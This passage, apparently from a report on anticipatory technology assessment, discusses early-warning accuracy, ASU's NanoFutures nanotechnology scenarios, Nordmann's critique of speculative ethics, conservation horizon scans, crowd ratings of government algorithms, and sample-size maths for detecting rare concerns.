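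The 88 cases aren't a representative sample of warnings either, since they come mostly from authors who thought governments overreact. 28 of their examples may have been real risks, which weakens their argument, but we can't infer much from this about how often a new and little-known warning will prove right.

### Choosing warnings before knowing the outcome

A fairer test would select warnings by date before checking which were correct. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University came closer by examining 31 public controversies about health risks from 1948 to 1971, which an earlier researcher had compiled. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his 2004 book, Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not. Warnings that journalists or their sources had hyped were no more or less likely to be valid than the rest. But all 31 were controversial enough to reach the news,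 which makes them very different from a concern that two people mention in a survey.

The closest test of early warnings comes from medicine. In *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, Venning (1982), a medical officer in Britain's health department, searched four leading medical journals from 1963 for what seemed to be the first reports of particular suspected drug reactions. Forty-seven of these reports were anecdotes, often about a single patient. Venning considered 28 of the anecdotes convincing on the evidence available at the time. In some, the reaction came immediately or returned when the patient took the drug again. The other 19 needed verification, which he looked for in 18 years of later literature and official records.

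Researchers had confirmed only seven of the 19 weakly supported reports. One of the seven, a report that oral contraceptives could cause heart attacks, took 13 years to gain general acceptance. The other 12 may have been false alarms, though some could have been real reactions too rare for anyone to report again. Venning counted 35 of the 47 reports as correct, but that total includes 28 that he accepted mainly on their original evidence. For weakly supported warnings, the better figure is seven out of 19, or 37 percent.

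That rate would easily justify checking a warning about a grave harm under the expected-harm argument, but it probably doesn't apply to the rare answers in a public consultation. Doctors wrote these reports after seeing a patient fall ill, and journal editors had already rejected the ones they found unconvincing. Participants in a consultation can only imagine the effects of a future technology. To learn how often they are right, researchers would have to record their concerns and check them years later, as some conservation scientists have done with their own lists of emerging issues.

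## Nanotechnology scenarios at Arizona State University

People can only discuss the effects of a future technology if somebody first describes it to them. From 2005, the Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University (CNS-ASU), funded by the National Science Foundation, worked on how to produce such descriptions. Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials and devices at a scale of billionths of a metre. A 2003 US law had called for social scientists to work alongside nanotechnologists in a way that could influence their research.

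CNS-ASU was the first large attempt to practise anticipatory governance, and it tried all three parts that Guston describes. Its staff wrote scenarios, convened citizens around the country and sent social researchers into laboratories. The main scenario project was NanoFutures.

### Writing and vetting the scenes

In *Negotiating Plausibility*, Cynthia Selin says that she and her colleagues at the centre began with short descriptions of imaginary products, which they called "naïve product scenes". The scenes read like technical sales literature. They had no plot and left out politics, economics and ethics, because the team wanted readers to bring their own concerns instead of reacting to the team's.

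They limited the subject to human identity, enhancement and biology, the centre's theme for 2007–2008. They drew on claims in scientific papers, popular science and science fiction to write ten scenes, and published six of them.

| Scene | Imagined product |
|---|---|
| Engineered Tissues | A system that prints tissue with blood vessels, and so can build new organs |
| Living with a Brain Chip | An implant that feeds information into the brain while the user rests |
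| Automated Sewer Surveillance | Very fast sequencing of the DNA in waste water, to screen large populations |
| Disease Detector | A device that tracks a person's proteins to catch illness before symptoms appear |
| Barless Prison | An injected drug that a radio signal activates if the prisoner crosses a boundary |
| Bionic Eyes | An implant that looks like a normal eye but can magnify and see in the dark |

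Before publishing its scenes, the team asked scientists and engineers to check them for technical mistakes. Wild claims about nanotechnology were common at the time, and sceptics could end a discussion by saying that a product was impossible. Few scientists wanted to take part. A mass mailing failed, even after the researchers delivered scenes by hand. Most who eventually took part already knew the centre or had worked on science policy.

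Each group considered whether the technology was possible within current understanding, whether there was a better way to get the same result, and what would make the scene more plausible. The scientists then suggested search terms, and colleagues at Georgia Tech used them to search 4,700 publications for existing research on the topic. Finally, the group drew up a roadmap of the research the product would need, with obstacles and estimated dates.

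Most scenes needed only small changes. A senior scientist said of the sewer scene, "Yes, that is exactly how it would work". The brain chip became a network of chips, because too little was known about where memory functions in the brain. Another scene described a tattoo of magnetic ink that its owner could rearrange with small electromagnets. An engineer calculated that the magnets would pull the ink out of the skin. He then worked out how to use the same effect for a removable tattoo, but the team dropped the original scene.

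### Plausibility as a filter

Selin concludes that people negotiate plausibility. Nobody can check a claim about the future against the facts, so its credibility depends on how well its supporters can argue for it. When scientists objected that nobody was doing the work described in a scene, the facilitator asked whether the device would function if researchers overcame one particular obstacle. After several rounds of such questions, the scientists had usually replaced a flat objection with a list of conditions under which the device could work. Selin describes the workshops, the literature search and the roadmaps as triangulation and doesn't claim that they validate a scene. She expects judgements of plausibility to change with time and context.

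She compares this with the usual practice, in which scientists predict, unchecked, what more money for their own field would do for society. The vetting was clearly better than that, but the vetters came from one university, mostly through personal contacts, and a different group might have approved different scenes.

A plausibility filter can also remove unusual impacts, because cutting a scene removes every effect that readers would have noticed in it. Someone reading about a tattoo that changes on command might have asked whether an employer could make staff display its logo during working hours. A tattoo that can be removed but not changed doesn't prompt this question. Yet the concern doesn't depend on magnets and would apply to any changeable display under the skin. The engineer had shown only that one mechanism would fail, not that its social effects could never occur.

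The team's earlier choices probably excluded more than the vetting did. Selin concedes that describing the future as a set of products frames it in terms of consumption, which may discourage deeper reflection on identity or religion. The literature search favoured topics that many researchers were already studying. The scientists who did the vetting judged only the technology, and the scenes left the social effects blank, so readers could still suggest very odd ones.

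CNS-ASU later found uses for both plausibility and implausibility. Implausible ideas help while people produce scenarios, because they disturb conventional thinking, and plausibility helps when people present the results. Assessors could therefore keep a rejected scene and attach the engineer's objection, so that readers could see whether a concern depended on the faulty detail.

### What the audiences added

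The NanoFutures website opened in May 2008. Foresight Institute's *Nanodot readers invited to create/edit nano-scenarios* reproduces the centre's invitation to "read, revise, rant". Visitors could edit the scenes in a wiki, adding social values or religious viewpoints, and argue about them in a forum. In *Envisioning nanotechnology*, Selin and Hudson call this open-source scenario planning. The centre invited social scientists, nanotechnologists, policy specialists, campaign groups, enthusiasts and former students of the university. Selin did not consider the former students representative of the public and noted that the method excluded people without internet access.

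In March 2008 CNS-ASU and its partners also held a National Citizens' Technology Forum, where 74 people at six sites deliberated on nanotechnology and human enhancement. They first read a 61-page background document that experts had checked. The participants attached great importance to equality.

NanoFutures deliberations on making fuels from sunlight produced the result that differs most from the surveys of the time. According to CNS-ASU's *Annual Report for Award #0531194* (2010), water and land use emerged as key issues in how the public understands new energy technologies. The deliberations also raised the possibility that such technologies would worsen existing inequalities.

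In 2007 the centre's researchers surveyed 1,015 Americans, who were less likely than people in many European countries to call nanotechnology morally acceptable. Most respondents to the centre's national survey also expected that only the wealthiest Americans would get nanotechnological enhancements. In a separate survey, 363 leading nanoscientists identified privacy, human enhancement, medicine and the environment as the areas most in need of new rules. The findings the centre reported from these surveys did not include water or land use.

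This is only weak evidence that scenarios bring out more concerns than surveys do. The surveys covered nanotechnology in general or enhancement, and an open question about solar fuels might also have produced answers about water and land. Inequality came up with both methods. If water and land were "key issues" in the deliberations, they were probably not rare concerns there.

### Nordmann's "if and then"

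Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science in Darmstadt, thought much of this kind of speculation was a mistake. In *If and Then* (2007), he criticises people on both sides of the debate about human enhancement. The article appeared a year before the NanoFutures website opened, but brain chips were among the futures he had in mind.

Nordmann describes a kind of sentence that begins with a merely possible technology and ends with a consequence that demands attention now. For example, if machines could connect directly to brains, they might read people's thoughts, so we must prepare to protect mental privacy. The final clause drops the "if". In his most extreme example, about ageing, he accepts that if we could make people immortal, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. Some enthusiasts shorten this to the claim that anyone who questions the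 research today is complicit in murder.

Nordmann identifies several ways in which writers lose the "if". One is to extend a trend. According to the draft minutes of one workshop, devices for paralysed patients had gone from transmitting 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits, or about five letters, and a similar rate of progress might match natural speech by 2020. Another is to make all technology look alike. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan called farming and plumbing attempts to transcend human nature, which makes radical enhancement seem like the next step. Nordmann replies that plumbing adapts the world to people whose limitations stay the same.

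A third way is to reverse the burden of proof. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that any scenario for 2050 without human-level artificial intelligence makes a big assumption that could prove false, and that it was therefore important to consider the alternative. Nordmann objects that being unable to rule something out isn't enough reason to take it seriously. He contrasts this with global warming, where people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real.

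Nordmann objects that such reasoning relies on credulity, since nobody has given good grounds for expecting the future it assumes. He also objects that it wastes attention, because "ethical concern is a scarce resource". *Against nanoethics*, a blog post about his argument, describes this as the opportunity cost of worrying about something that may never happen. The neglected developments he lists include deep-brain stimulation, which was already altering patients' movements and moods, new materials, and the radio tags used in "smart" environments.

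His last complaint is that radical enhancement is unintelligible. He argues that people cannot imagine themselves as fundamentally different beings, so they have no basis for judging whether such beings would be better off. Instead they break a person down into separate traits and imagine more of each.

Nordmann does not want to ban speculation. He is happy for philosophers to use science fiction in thought experiments, such as asking whether you would choose your own body if you could have any other. He also wants ethicists to question the visions that scientists use to justify current research.

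Some of his examples look less far-fetched now. Brain implants have since decoded paralysed people's attempted speech at dozens of words a minute, though later than the workshop had suggested. He also listed the proposal to hold intelligent machines criminally responsible. AI agents now carry out long software tasks on their own, and it is a practical question who should answer for the damage they do. But picking out only the speculations that now look plausible repeats the error of judging warnings by hindsight. Nobody has abolished ageing, and the molecular factories that were supposed to bring global abundance have not been built.

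### Preparing without a picture of the future

Some years later, Nordmann argued in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation* that people can prepare for the future without trying to know what it will be like. For example, firefighters train for an aeroplane crashing into a nuclear power station, which can happen in the world as we know it, since versions of such accidents have happened before. Nordmann calls this the future in a trivial sense, and he includes rising sea levels in it.

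A non-trivial future is one in which new technology has transformed the world, its inhabitants and their values. Nordmann considers it incoherent to anticipate such a future, because doing so requires knowledge that nobody can have. He also considers it paternalistic to judge its technologies by our values on behalf of people who will have different ones. He would keep scenarios but present them as proposals for another way of living. Readers could then judge them as tourists judge a foreign country, without asking whether they will come true.

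He thinks trying too hard to imagine the future can make people miss what is in front of them. Fracking was an old idea, but it surprised policymakers and technology assessors because they expected the latest scientific developments to determine how the world would get its energy.

Fracking is a good argument against looking only at new inventions, but a weaker one against looking for neglected impacts, since a search that included new uses of old techniques might have found it. Nordmann's distinction is also hard to apply to particular cases. The sewer scene combined ordinary sewers with a faster version of an existing laboratory method, and since 2020 health agencies in many countries have tested sewage for the coronavirus without needing a transformed society.

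### Replies to Nordmann

Grunwald, a German philosopher of technology, accepts that if the criticism is right, large parts of the ethics of nanotechnology are misguided. He proposes treating the speculative work as exploratory philosophy instead of applied ethics. In later work, which Nordmann cites with approval, he recommends studying visions of the future to learn about present society. This concedes a great deal to the criticism, because the contributions to NanoFutures would then be evidence of what people hoped and feared in 2008, but not of what nanotechnology was likely to do.

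Guston concedes much less. In a passage that Nordmann quotes, Guston warns that an "ethical ostrich that hides from the future to focus on the present" may help to perpetuate present injustices. He also thinks that people exercise their freedom when they try to anticipate the future, whereas Nordmann suspects that they are accepting whatever technology will bring. Guston is right that somebody will plan for the future even if ethicists don't, but this does not answer the complaint about scarce attention.

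The reply most relevant to rare impacts is in *Dirty hands, speculative minds, and smart machines* (Michelfelder, 2011), which argues that speculation can bring out values people might otherwise overlook, suggest new ways to frame an issue, and allow "questions to be raised that might otherwise go unvoiced". The expected-harm argument also supports preparing for some unlikely outcomes, but it needs a probability, which a scene doesn't supply.

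Both sides can be partly right, because noticing a possible impact takes far less effort than acting on it. A few hours spent on the brain chip scene take little attention away from nanoparticle toxicity. Nordmann's objection becomes serious when somebody proposes a research programme or a law based on the scene alone.

Selin admits that it often makes more sense to discuss toxicity, equity and access as present problems. The centre's later method started from the present. *Envisioning Urban Nanotechnologies through the Futurescape City Tours* (Selin, 2016) describes how residents walked around their city, took photographs, talked with experts and then used the images in their deliberations.

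*Enacting anticipatory heuristics* (2023) quotes René von Schomberg, who criticises product scenes for a different reason. He argues that a scene presents a solution and so hides the question of what the problem is. Barless Prison, for example, invites readers to discuss the drug's risks but gives them little reason to ask whether a country should imprison fewer people.

### Effects on laboratories and policy

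The best evidence that the centre changed anything comes from its work in laboratories. A spin-off project placed social researchers in 20 laboratories around the world. CNS-ASU reported that this tended to make scientists more aware of the social side of their work and sometimes changed what they did, often with lasting effects. However, the centre was evaluating itself and relied on project reports and unpublished manuscripts. Members of one laboratory said that even the vetting sessions had benefited their students, by getting them to think about where the technology might lead, beyond the tedium of daily experiments.

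There is less evidence of an effect on policy. The centre gave survey data to government officials and concluded that citizens could produce useful recommendations on highly technical subjects, but neither shows that an official decided anything differently.

*Enacting anticipatory heuristics* examines a non-exhaustive selection of 17 anticipatory exercises and finds that most, like NanoFutures, gave no evidence of how they later affected research and innovation. In many of them, the organisers wrote the scenarios and other people commented, as also happened in NanoFutures. Only five explicitly questioned the purposes of the technology.

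### Science fiction since 2017

Another centre at the university, the Center for Science and the Imagination, has since brought back characters and plots. It opened in 2012 and brings together science-fiction authors, artists and experts in small teams, which usually start with a workshop and then produce stories, artworks and essays for a free book. In *Seven science fictional affordances for technology assessment*, Eschrich, Finn and Wylie (2026) discuss books from 2017 to 2025 on space exploration, solar energy and nuclear waste storage. Federal bodies including NASA and the Department of Energy supported these books.

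The seven features they identify in their approach include attention to unforeseen consequences and to marginalised perspectives. In Andrew Dana Hudson's story "Under the Grid", Detroit has built scaffolding for a solar roof over the city, and property owners must generate power in the space above their homes. A chronically ill woman uses her space to shelter migratory birds, and her homeowners' association threatens to evict her. In Deji Bryce Olukotun's "The Scent of the Freetails", a solar-powered community near San Antonio limits outdoor lighting to protect wildlife and the view of the stars. A father considering a move there worries about the safety of his daughter, who has a prosthetic leg.

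A poll about solar power would probably not rank either problem near the top. Both depend on particular circumstances, such as an illness, a prosthetic leg or a local rule about lighting, which an author has to invent to have a story. The NanoFutures scenes omitted such details by design, and readers had to supply them.

The contributors may still miss many impacts that other people would think of. Each book has about 15 to 30 contributors, and Eschrich and colleagues acknowledge that they tend to be better off than average and to work at universities or other high-status institutions. Eschrich and colleagues do not claim to have measured the books' effect on readers or policy, and they do not compare the stories with a survey. A simple test would be to describe the San Antonio community to a few hundred people, ask what could go wrong there, and see whether anyone mentions the dark pavements.

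## The global conservation horizon scan

Organisers can also look for unusual impacts by giving an issue more points if few people know about it. A panel of conservation specialists led by William Sutherland of the University of Cambridge has done this since 2009. Each year it publishes about 15 little-known issues that could affect wild species and habitats within roughly a decade. The first list, *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2010*, included new pollutants, invasive species, and new biological and digital technologies.

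*A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* explains how Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues chose 15 issues, one of which concerns military drones. Many drones in Ukraine now trail a fibre-optic cable, which, unlike a radio link, an enemy cannot jam. Each drone typically leaves behind 5 to 20 kilometres of plastic cable, which can kill birds and mammals and may last for centuries. Few people would mention this in a general survey about threats to wildlife.

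### From 96 suggestions to 15 issues

The panel's 26 members were scientists, practitioners and policymakers. Each submitted two to five issues, drawing on their own research or asking around by email, on social media and in conversation. They estimate they consulted 700 people. People outside the panel suggested five of the final 15 issues, including the drone cables.

The members submitted 96 issues. The organisers set aside six about recent shifts in funding and merged two pairs of duplicates, which left 88. Being submitted twice did not move an issue up the ranking, as it would have in a consultation that ranks issues by how often people name them.

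Every member then privately gave each issue a single score from 1 to 1000 for its novelty and potential impact. In *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014*, an issue scores 1000 if it is poorly known and likely to have substantial environmental effects. It scores 1 if it is well known, or if it is poorly known but unlikely to have such effects. Tropical deforestation should therefore score close to 1 despite the damage it does, as should an obscure and trivial issue like the glowing display in the smart-meter example.

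The organisers converted each member's scores to ranks, so someone who scored everything highly had no more influence than a stricter colleague. They also handed out the list in three different orders, because people tire as they score. Because each score combined novelty and impact, a middling one could mean that an issue was serious but already partly known, or mild but completely new.

In a second test, the organisers counted an issue as too well known if more than 55 percent of the panel (at least 15 of the 26 members) had heard of it. Three issues failed. Members could still argue for keeping a well-known or low-ranked issue if they thought it significant enough, and they saved one this way. After a few other changes, 35 issues remained.

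Because of the novelty rule, the final list is not a ranking of threats. The panel left out cuts to conservation funding because they were already happening and widely discussed, though the cuts may well do more damage over the next decade than drone cables.

Before the discussion, each member looked more closely at four or five issues that somebody else had submitted, so three or four people examined a typical issue. This was a sensible precaution, because groups in the hidden-profile experiments neglected facts that only one member knew. A member who has researched an issue for the group has a reason to report what the others don't know.

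The panel met in September 2025, with three members joining online. They debated the 35 issues one at a time and rescored each on the same scale right after discussing it. The organisers then converted the scores to ranks and took the 15 issues with the best median rank. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* used the same process of discussion and rescoring, and explains that the anonymous second score lets people revise a private judgement after hearing others' information and reasoning.

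Using the median makes it harder for an issue with a few strong supporters to succeed. Suppose 10 of the 26 members rank an issue first and the other 16 rank it 20th. Its median rank is 20, so it loses to an issue that everyone ranks 14th. If the organisers used the average instead, the first issue would win, at 12.7 against 14. The panel rewards issues that few people have heard of, but most members still have to find an issue convincing once they hear about it. An issue that only one expert understands well enough to fear will probably fail.

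Scoring also favours broad issues. According to the biological engineering scan, a topic such as "regulation of bioengineering" typically scores higher than a single specific issue because it includes many smaller ones. Organisers therefore try to make submissions similarly detailed, so that precise issues like the drone cables aren't at a disadvantage.

### Two kinds of Delphi study

Sutherland's panel calls its procedure a modified Delphi technique, but the original technique had a different purpose. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) presents it as a way to obtain the most reliable consensus from a group of experts. *The Delphi Method* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975) describes the conventional form, in which a small team summarises the answers after each round and sends out a new questionnaire. Respondents can then change their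 replies without learning who gave which answer.

For example, the team might ask 20 experts when half of all adults will take weight-loss drugs. The first answers might range from 2035 to 2080. After seeing the median, experts at the extremes may move towards it. Dalkey (1968) reports in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that opinions converged from one round to the next in most of the experiments at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

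Experts' answers may converge because they have learned from one another or because they have given in to the majority. An expert who knows something the others don't may start as an outlier and feel pressure to move. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, concluded that the conventional Delphi method was unreliable and lacked scientific validation. He wanted to replace it with more rigorous questionnaires, except perhaps as an informal aid to discovery, which is closer to how the conservation panel uses it.

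Murray Turoff introduced the policy Delphi in 1969 for policy questions, which he thought have no experts, "only informed advocates and referees". He also thought that a decision-maker wants a group to present the options and the evidence, not make the decision. The organisers therefore seek the strongest opposing views. They recruit 10 to 50 people from the various sides, and Turoff suggests adding a few lateral thinkers and devil's advocates.

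The respondents propose options, take positions, give their reasons, assess each other's reasons and reconsider the options. They rate options on desirability and feasibility, and arguments on importance and confidence. The scales have no neutral point, though anyone can decline to judge. When the votes split, the organisers ask for more comments.

Turoff recommends a simple measure of how far groups disagree. Organisers take each group's average vote on an item and add up the differences between every pair of groups. If farmers average 1 on a four-point scale, doctors 2 and conservationists 4, the differences are 1, 3 and 2, for a total of 6. Ranking items by this total puts the most divisive first, whereas the conservation panel's median tends to rank them lower.

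The scan for 2026 includes the possibility that people on weight-loss drugs will eat less beef, so that farmers need less pasture and some land returns to nature. Nobody has yet documented such a change in land use. Sutherland's panel asked only whether the issue was new to conservationists and could matter to them. An ordinary Delphi study might instead seek an agreed estimate of how much land would return to nature, and a policy Delphi might collect the best arguments for and against governments buying it.

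In Stirling's terms, a policy Delphi opens up a question, while an ordinary Delphi study usually closes it down. The conservation panel opens up the agenda by looking for neglected issues, then closes it down by publishing only 15. It could easily add a short list of the issues its members disagreed about most.

### What became of the first 15

In *Ten years on*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) tracked each of the 15 issues from their 2009 list in the scientific literature and the news media.

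| Outcome after ten years | Issues |
|---|---|
| Widespread attention and effects | 5 |
| Moderate effects | 6 |
| Low effects | 1 |
| Had not emerged | 3 |

The five issues that grew most included pollution by microplastics (tiny fragments of plastic), synthetic meat, and environmental uses of mobile sensors. The reviewers also found that 12 conservation organisations had become more aware of most of the issues, and more involved in them, since 2009.

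This is much better evidence than the histories of asbestos and mercury, because the panel chose its issues before anyone could know the outcome and so couldn't select them with hindsight. Five of the 15 issues (33 percent) succeeded by a strict standard, and 11 (73 percent) did if moderate effects also count. Either would be an impressive rate for issues that few people in the field knew about.

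The organisers assessed their own scan, using literature and news coverage, which are better measures of attention than of harm. A topic can get wide news coverage without having much effect on wildlife. The scan may also have caused some of the attention that later counted as its success. In the scan for 2026, Sutherland and colleagues accept that nobody can determine whether naming an issue affected how it developed.

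A warning that helps prevent a problem can also look like a failure. The 2016 scan raised the possibility that melting sea ice would open the central Arctic Ocean to unregulated fishing. An international agreement that took effect in 2021 prevents this for at least 16 years. If the scan helped bring about the agreement, it succeeded as an early warning, but a reviewer who looked only for unregulated fishing would find none.

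Other successes depend on a generous reading. The 2016 scan listed artificial superintelligence, which the panel's ten-year retrospective describes as having developed rapidly. It cites conservationists' use of AI to identify species, process recordings and draw maps, none of which requires superintelligence. The topic was so broad that almost any progress in AI would have counted as a success. The retrospective discusses only six of the 2016 issues, so it can't provide a success rate.

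Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025), a news report on the latest scan, argues that the scan's purpose is preparedness rather than accuracy. This is a reasonable aim, but it also needs a test, because conservation organisations would have become more aware of microplastics after 2009 whether or not they had read the scan. *Conservation issues on the horizon* (2019), written by the organisers for the Applied Ecologists Blog, repeats a remark that the project may be the most effective thing its British research funder has ever paid for. It says many participants would agree, but their enthusiasm doesn't show that anyone was better prepared.

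### The issues the panel missed

The ten-year review started from the 15 issues on the list, so it could not show how many important issues the list had missed. Its figures would be the same whether 20 or 100 issues as big as the top five emerged in conservation during that decade, but the panel would have caught a quarter of them in the first case and only 5 percent in the second.

A global list can also omit issues that matter mainly in one region. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* notes that regional and national scans are valuable because issues vary in intensity and impact between regions, and countries differ in how they can respond.

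Organisers could measure some of their misses with fairly little effort. In 2025 Sutherland's panel scored and rejected more than 70 issues. In 2035 independent reviewers could check these alongside the chosen 15, without knowing which were which, to see whether the chosen issues had grown more than the rejected ones. This test would miss issues that no one had submitted. To find those, reviewers would need a separate list of the decade's most important developments, ideally from people who had never seen the scan.

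What the panel misses also depends on whom it consults. *Aligning Horizon Scanning Approaches with Differing Needs and Topics*, a paper about chemicals and waste, points out that scientific debate favours subjects that are easy to fund and publish, and the concerns of countries that can pay for research. It recommends horizon scanning to counter these biases, but that works only if the scanners consult people whom the biases exclude. Sutherland's panel reports that just over 10 percent of the people it consulted came from outside Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Japan, although most of the world's population lives outside those places.

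### AI in the scan for 2026

Three of the 15 issues for 2026 involve AI. One concerns very small models that can recognise animals on a cheap, battery-powered sensor without an internet connection. The panel did not plan to use AI to find issues, but the organisers realised while preparing for the workshop that two submissions had been written with generative AI. They reviewed both and examined them more strictly than the others during the workshop, and neither reached the final 15.

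This is very weak evidence about whether AI can find good issues. If the panel had picked 15 of the 88 issues at random, it would still have had a 69 percent chance of choosing neither of those two. The extra scrutiny may also have counted against them. A fair comparison would require AI agents and people to do the same task under the same conditions.

The European Union has used AI on a much larger scale in a related exercise. An AI-assisted analysis of 87 key sources found more than 8,000 research gaps, which an expert panel reduced to 127 priority questions, according to *Research priorities for the long-term strategic research agenda for biodiversity* (Publications Office of the EU, 2026). The aim was to set priorities, and *Trouble on the horizon*, a paper about invasive species, warns against confusing surveys of priority issues with horizon scanning.

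This kind of analysis can produce a very long list quickly, but the list depends on what the chosen sources cover. The EU's 87 sources included journal articles, international assessments and the results of EU-funded projects. Sutherland's panel took its evidence about drone cables from the American broadcaster NPR, an environmental observatory and a foreign-policy institute, and it heard about the problem because a member asked around.

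## Crowd ratings of government algorithms

Sutherland's panel of specialists consulted about 700 people for its list. Organisers without such a network can pay strangers online instead. *Crowdsourcing Impacts* (Barnett and Diakopoulos, 2022) was an early test of whether a paid crowd can anticipate the effects of algorithms that US government bodies use.

The data came from Algorithm Tips, a database that helps journalists find stories about government algorithms. One algorithm looks for fraud in the Medicare health programme, for example, and another scores how comfortable streets are for pedestrians. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, read a brief description of each algorithm. They rated from 1 to 5 whether it "has the potential to create negative impacts in society" and explained their rating.

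Workers rated 765 algorithms between 2019 and 2022. Barnett and Diakopoulos trained a program to discard explanations that made no sense or gave no reason, which removed about a third of them. This left 2,560 explanations covering 745 algorithms, an average of 3.4 per algorithm. Only 20 percent of the algorithms kept all five explanations.

Barnett and Diakopoulos then used a topic model, a statistical program that finds words that tend to occur in the same texts. If "doctor", "hospital" and "patient" often appear together, the program groups them into a topic, which a researcher labels "healthcare" after reading some of the texts. The program treats each text as a mixture of topics. Their model also used a numerical representation of each sentence's meaning, which helps to group texts that make the same point in different words. It produced 53 topics. They dropped one that consisted of phrases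 like "I think that" and merged the others by hand into 21 topics of four kinds.

| Kind of topic | Topics | Explanations with at least one | Rarest topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence (a general verdict) | Positive, neutral, negative | 69% | Negative (5.6%) |
| Societal domain | Children, Covid-19, education, environment, fraud prevention, other healthcare, infrastructure, mental health, public safety | 67% | Children (0.9%) |
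| Impact type | Decision making, efficiency, financial costs, large scope, risk assessment, sustainability | 62% | Large scope (5.5%) |
| Concern about the algorithm | Bias, harmful results, privacy | 40% | Bias and harmful results (9.5% each) |

One rater's explanation contained 3 topics on average. Two raters covered 5 topics between them, three covered 6.5, four covered 7.8 and five covered 8.7, so each additional rater contributed fewer new topics. Barnett and Diakopoulos suggest that five raters may be enough for a robust evaluation. They also checked a few algorithms with more than five ratings, and everything except impact types seemed to level off at five.

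This is good evidence that five people notice more than one person does, but the levelling off is harder to interpret. About two of the 8.7 topics were valence, which is not an impact. The curve also had to flatten eventually, because there were only 21 topics to find, no matter how many new things the raters said. In the main data, each extra rater added about 0.3 concerns about the algorithm, with no sign of slowing. Barnett and Diakopoulos did not assess the quality of the extra topics, and they admit that the crowd may have provided only "cognitive volume".

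### What a topic model leaves out

Topic models are good at finding what many people say. A model has a fixed number of topics and adjusts them to account for the texts as well as possible. A topic that fits 300 explanations improves the result far more than one that fits a single explanation, so a concern that only one person raises will almost never get its own topic. The model will instead describe it as a mixture of topics formed from other people's answers.

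In the smart-meter example, the 60 answers about burglars and the two about a former partner would share most of their words and much of their meaning, because both are about someone using the readings to tell whether anybody is home. A topic model would probably group all 62 together, and the council might reasonably label the topic "burglary".

The least common of the 21 topics, children, appeared in about 23 explanations. A concern that only one or two raters raised could not appear on the list as its own topic.

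Some of the explanations contained unusual concerns. One algorithm predicted which factories most needed an inspection. Raters worried that it could cause factories to close unnecessarily, and that workers would lose their jobs and health insurance and suffer poor mental health. Another rater feared that firefighters who relied on a map of high-risk areas would neglect the places it had missed. These are indirect impacts like those in Coates's chains, but they appear in the results as "healthcare", "mental health" and "harmful results". Readers can learn about the specific concerns only because Barnett and Diakopoulos read many of the explanations themselves and described a few.

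Barnett and Diakopoulos also compared their topics with a published list of ethical concerns about algorithms. They could not match three of the concerns: that people can't understand how an algorithm reaches its results, that it may transform society, and that it may be unclear who is responsible for the harm it does. They point out that the raters saw only brief descriptions, tended to think on a smaller scale, and were not asked about responsibility. But a few raters may have raised these concerns anyway, and the topic model could have absorbed them into larger topics.

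A topic model can still help someone find rare concerns if they use it to decide what to read. Barnett and Diakopoulos counted a topic as present if it made up more than 5 percent of an explanation. About one percent of explanations, or roughly 26, had no topic above this threshold, so the researchers assigned each one to its largest topic. These explanations may just have been vague, but they would have been a sensible place to look for new concerns.

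### How many people to ask

Organisers can't find a concern that nobody raised, however they analyse the answers. Suppose a share *p* of the population would raise a particular concern if asked. A randomly chosen person fails to raise it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* such people all fail to raise it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so at least one of them raises it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

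A later study of personal chatbots had a sample of 106 people. If one percent of people would raise a given concern, a sample of that size has about a 66 percent chance of including at least one of them. A 95 percent chance requires 299 people.

| Share of people who would raise the concern | Chance that 5 people catch it | Chance that 106 people catch it | People needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
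| 20% | 67% | Over 99.9% | 14 |
| 5% | 23% | 99.6% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 66% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 10% | 2,995 |

For rare concerns, the number in the last column is roughly 3 divided by *p*, so a concern ten times rarer needs about ten times as many people. These figures are for one concern at a time, but the long tail contains many. If there are 100 concerns, each raised by one percent of people, a sample of 106 people will miss about 34 of them on average, and a sample of 299 will still miss about five.

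Software designers use the same formula to decide how many people should try out a product. According to MeasuringU's *Sample Sizes for Usability Studies*, Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer found in 1993 that a user had, on average, a 31 percent chance of running into any given problem. At that rate, five users would find about 85 percent of the problems, which is the basis of a popular rule that five users are enough.

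An average can hide rare problems, however. If each user of a product has a 60 percent chance of hitting each of ten problems and a 2 percent chance for each of ten others, the average is still 31 percent. Five users would find nearly all of the common problems but only about one of the rare ones, or 54 percent of the total.

Organisers need even more people if they ignore anything that comes up only once. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020) describes a calculator by Fugard and Potts that allows for this. A researcher needs 29 participants to have an 80 percent chance of hearing a theme at least twice if 10 percent of people hold it. By the same reasoning, a 95 percent chance of hearing a one-percent concern at least twice requires 473 people, compared with 299 to hear it at least once.

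### Estimating what nobody has mentioned yet

Organisers usually don't know *p* for a concern that nobody has raised, but they can use the number of concerns raised exactly once to estimate how much is missing. I. J. Good developed this method from an idea of Alan Turing's, and the two had used such estimates in code-breaking during the Second World War. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of types seen once divided by the total number of observations, which gives the approximate chance that the next observation will be of a new type.

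For example, 40 people might say what could go wrong with an algorithm that decides who gets housing benefit. They mention 12 different concerns a total of 50 times. Three come up 20, 10 and 8 times, another three come up twice each, and six come up once each. The Good–Turing estimate is 6 ÷ 50, so about 12 percent of further mentions would be of a concern not yet on the list.

The answers people gave can be used to estimate the chance that the next mention would raise a new concern. Six of the 50 mentions raised a concern that nobody else did, so if one of the 50 were picked at random and treated as the last, it would have a 12% chance of being new at that point. If the order of the answers doesn't matter, the next mention should have a similar chance of being new.

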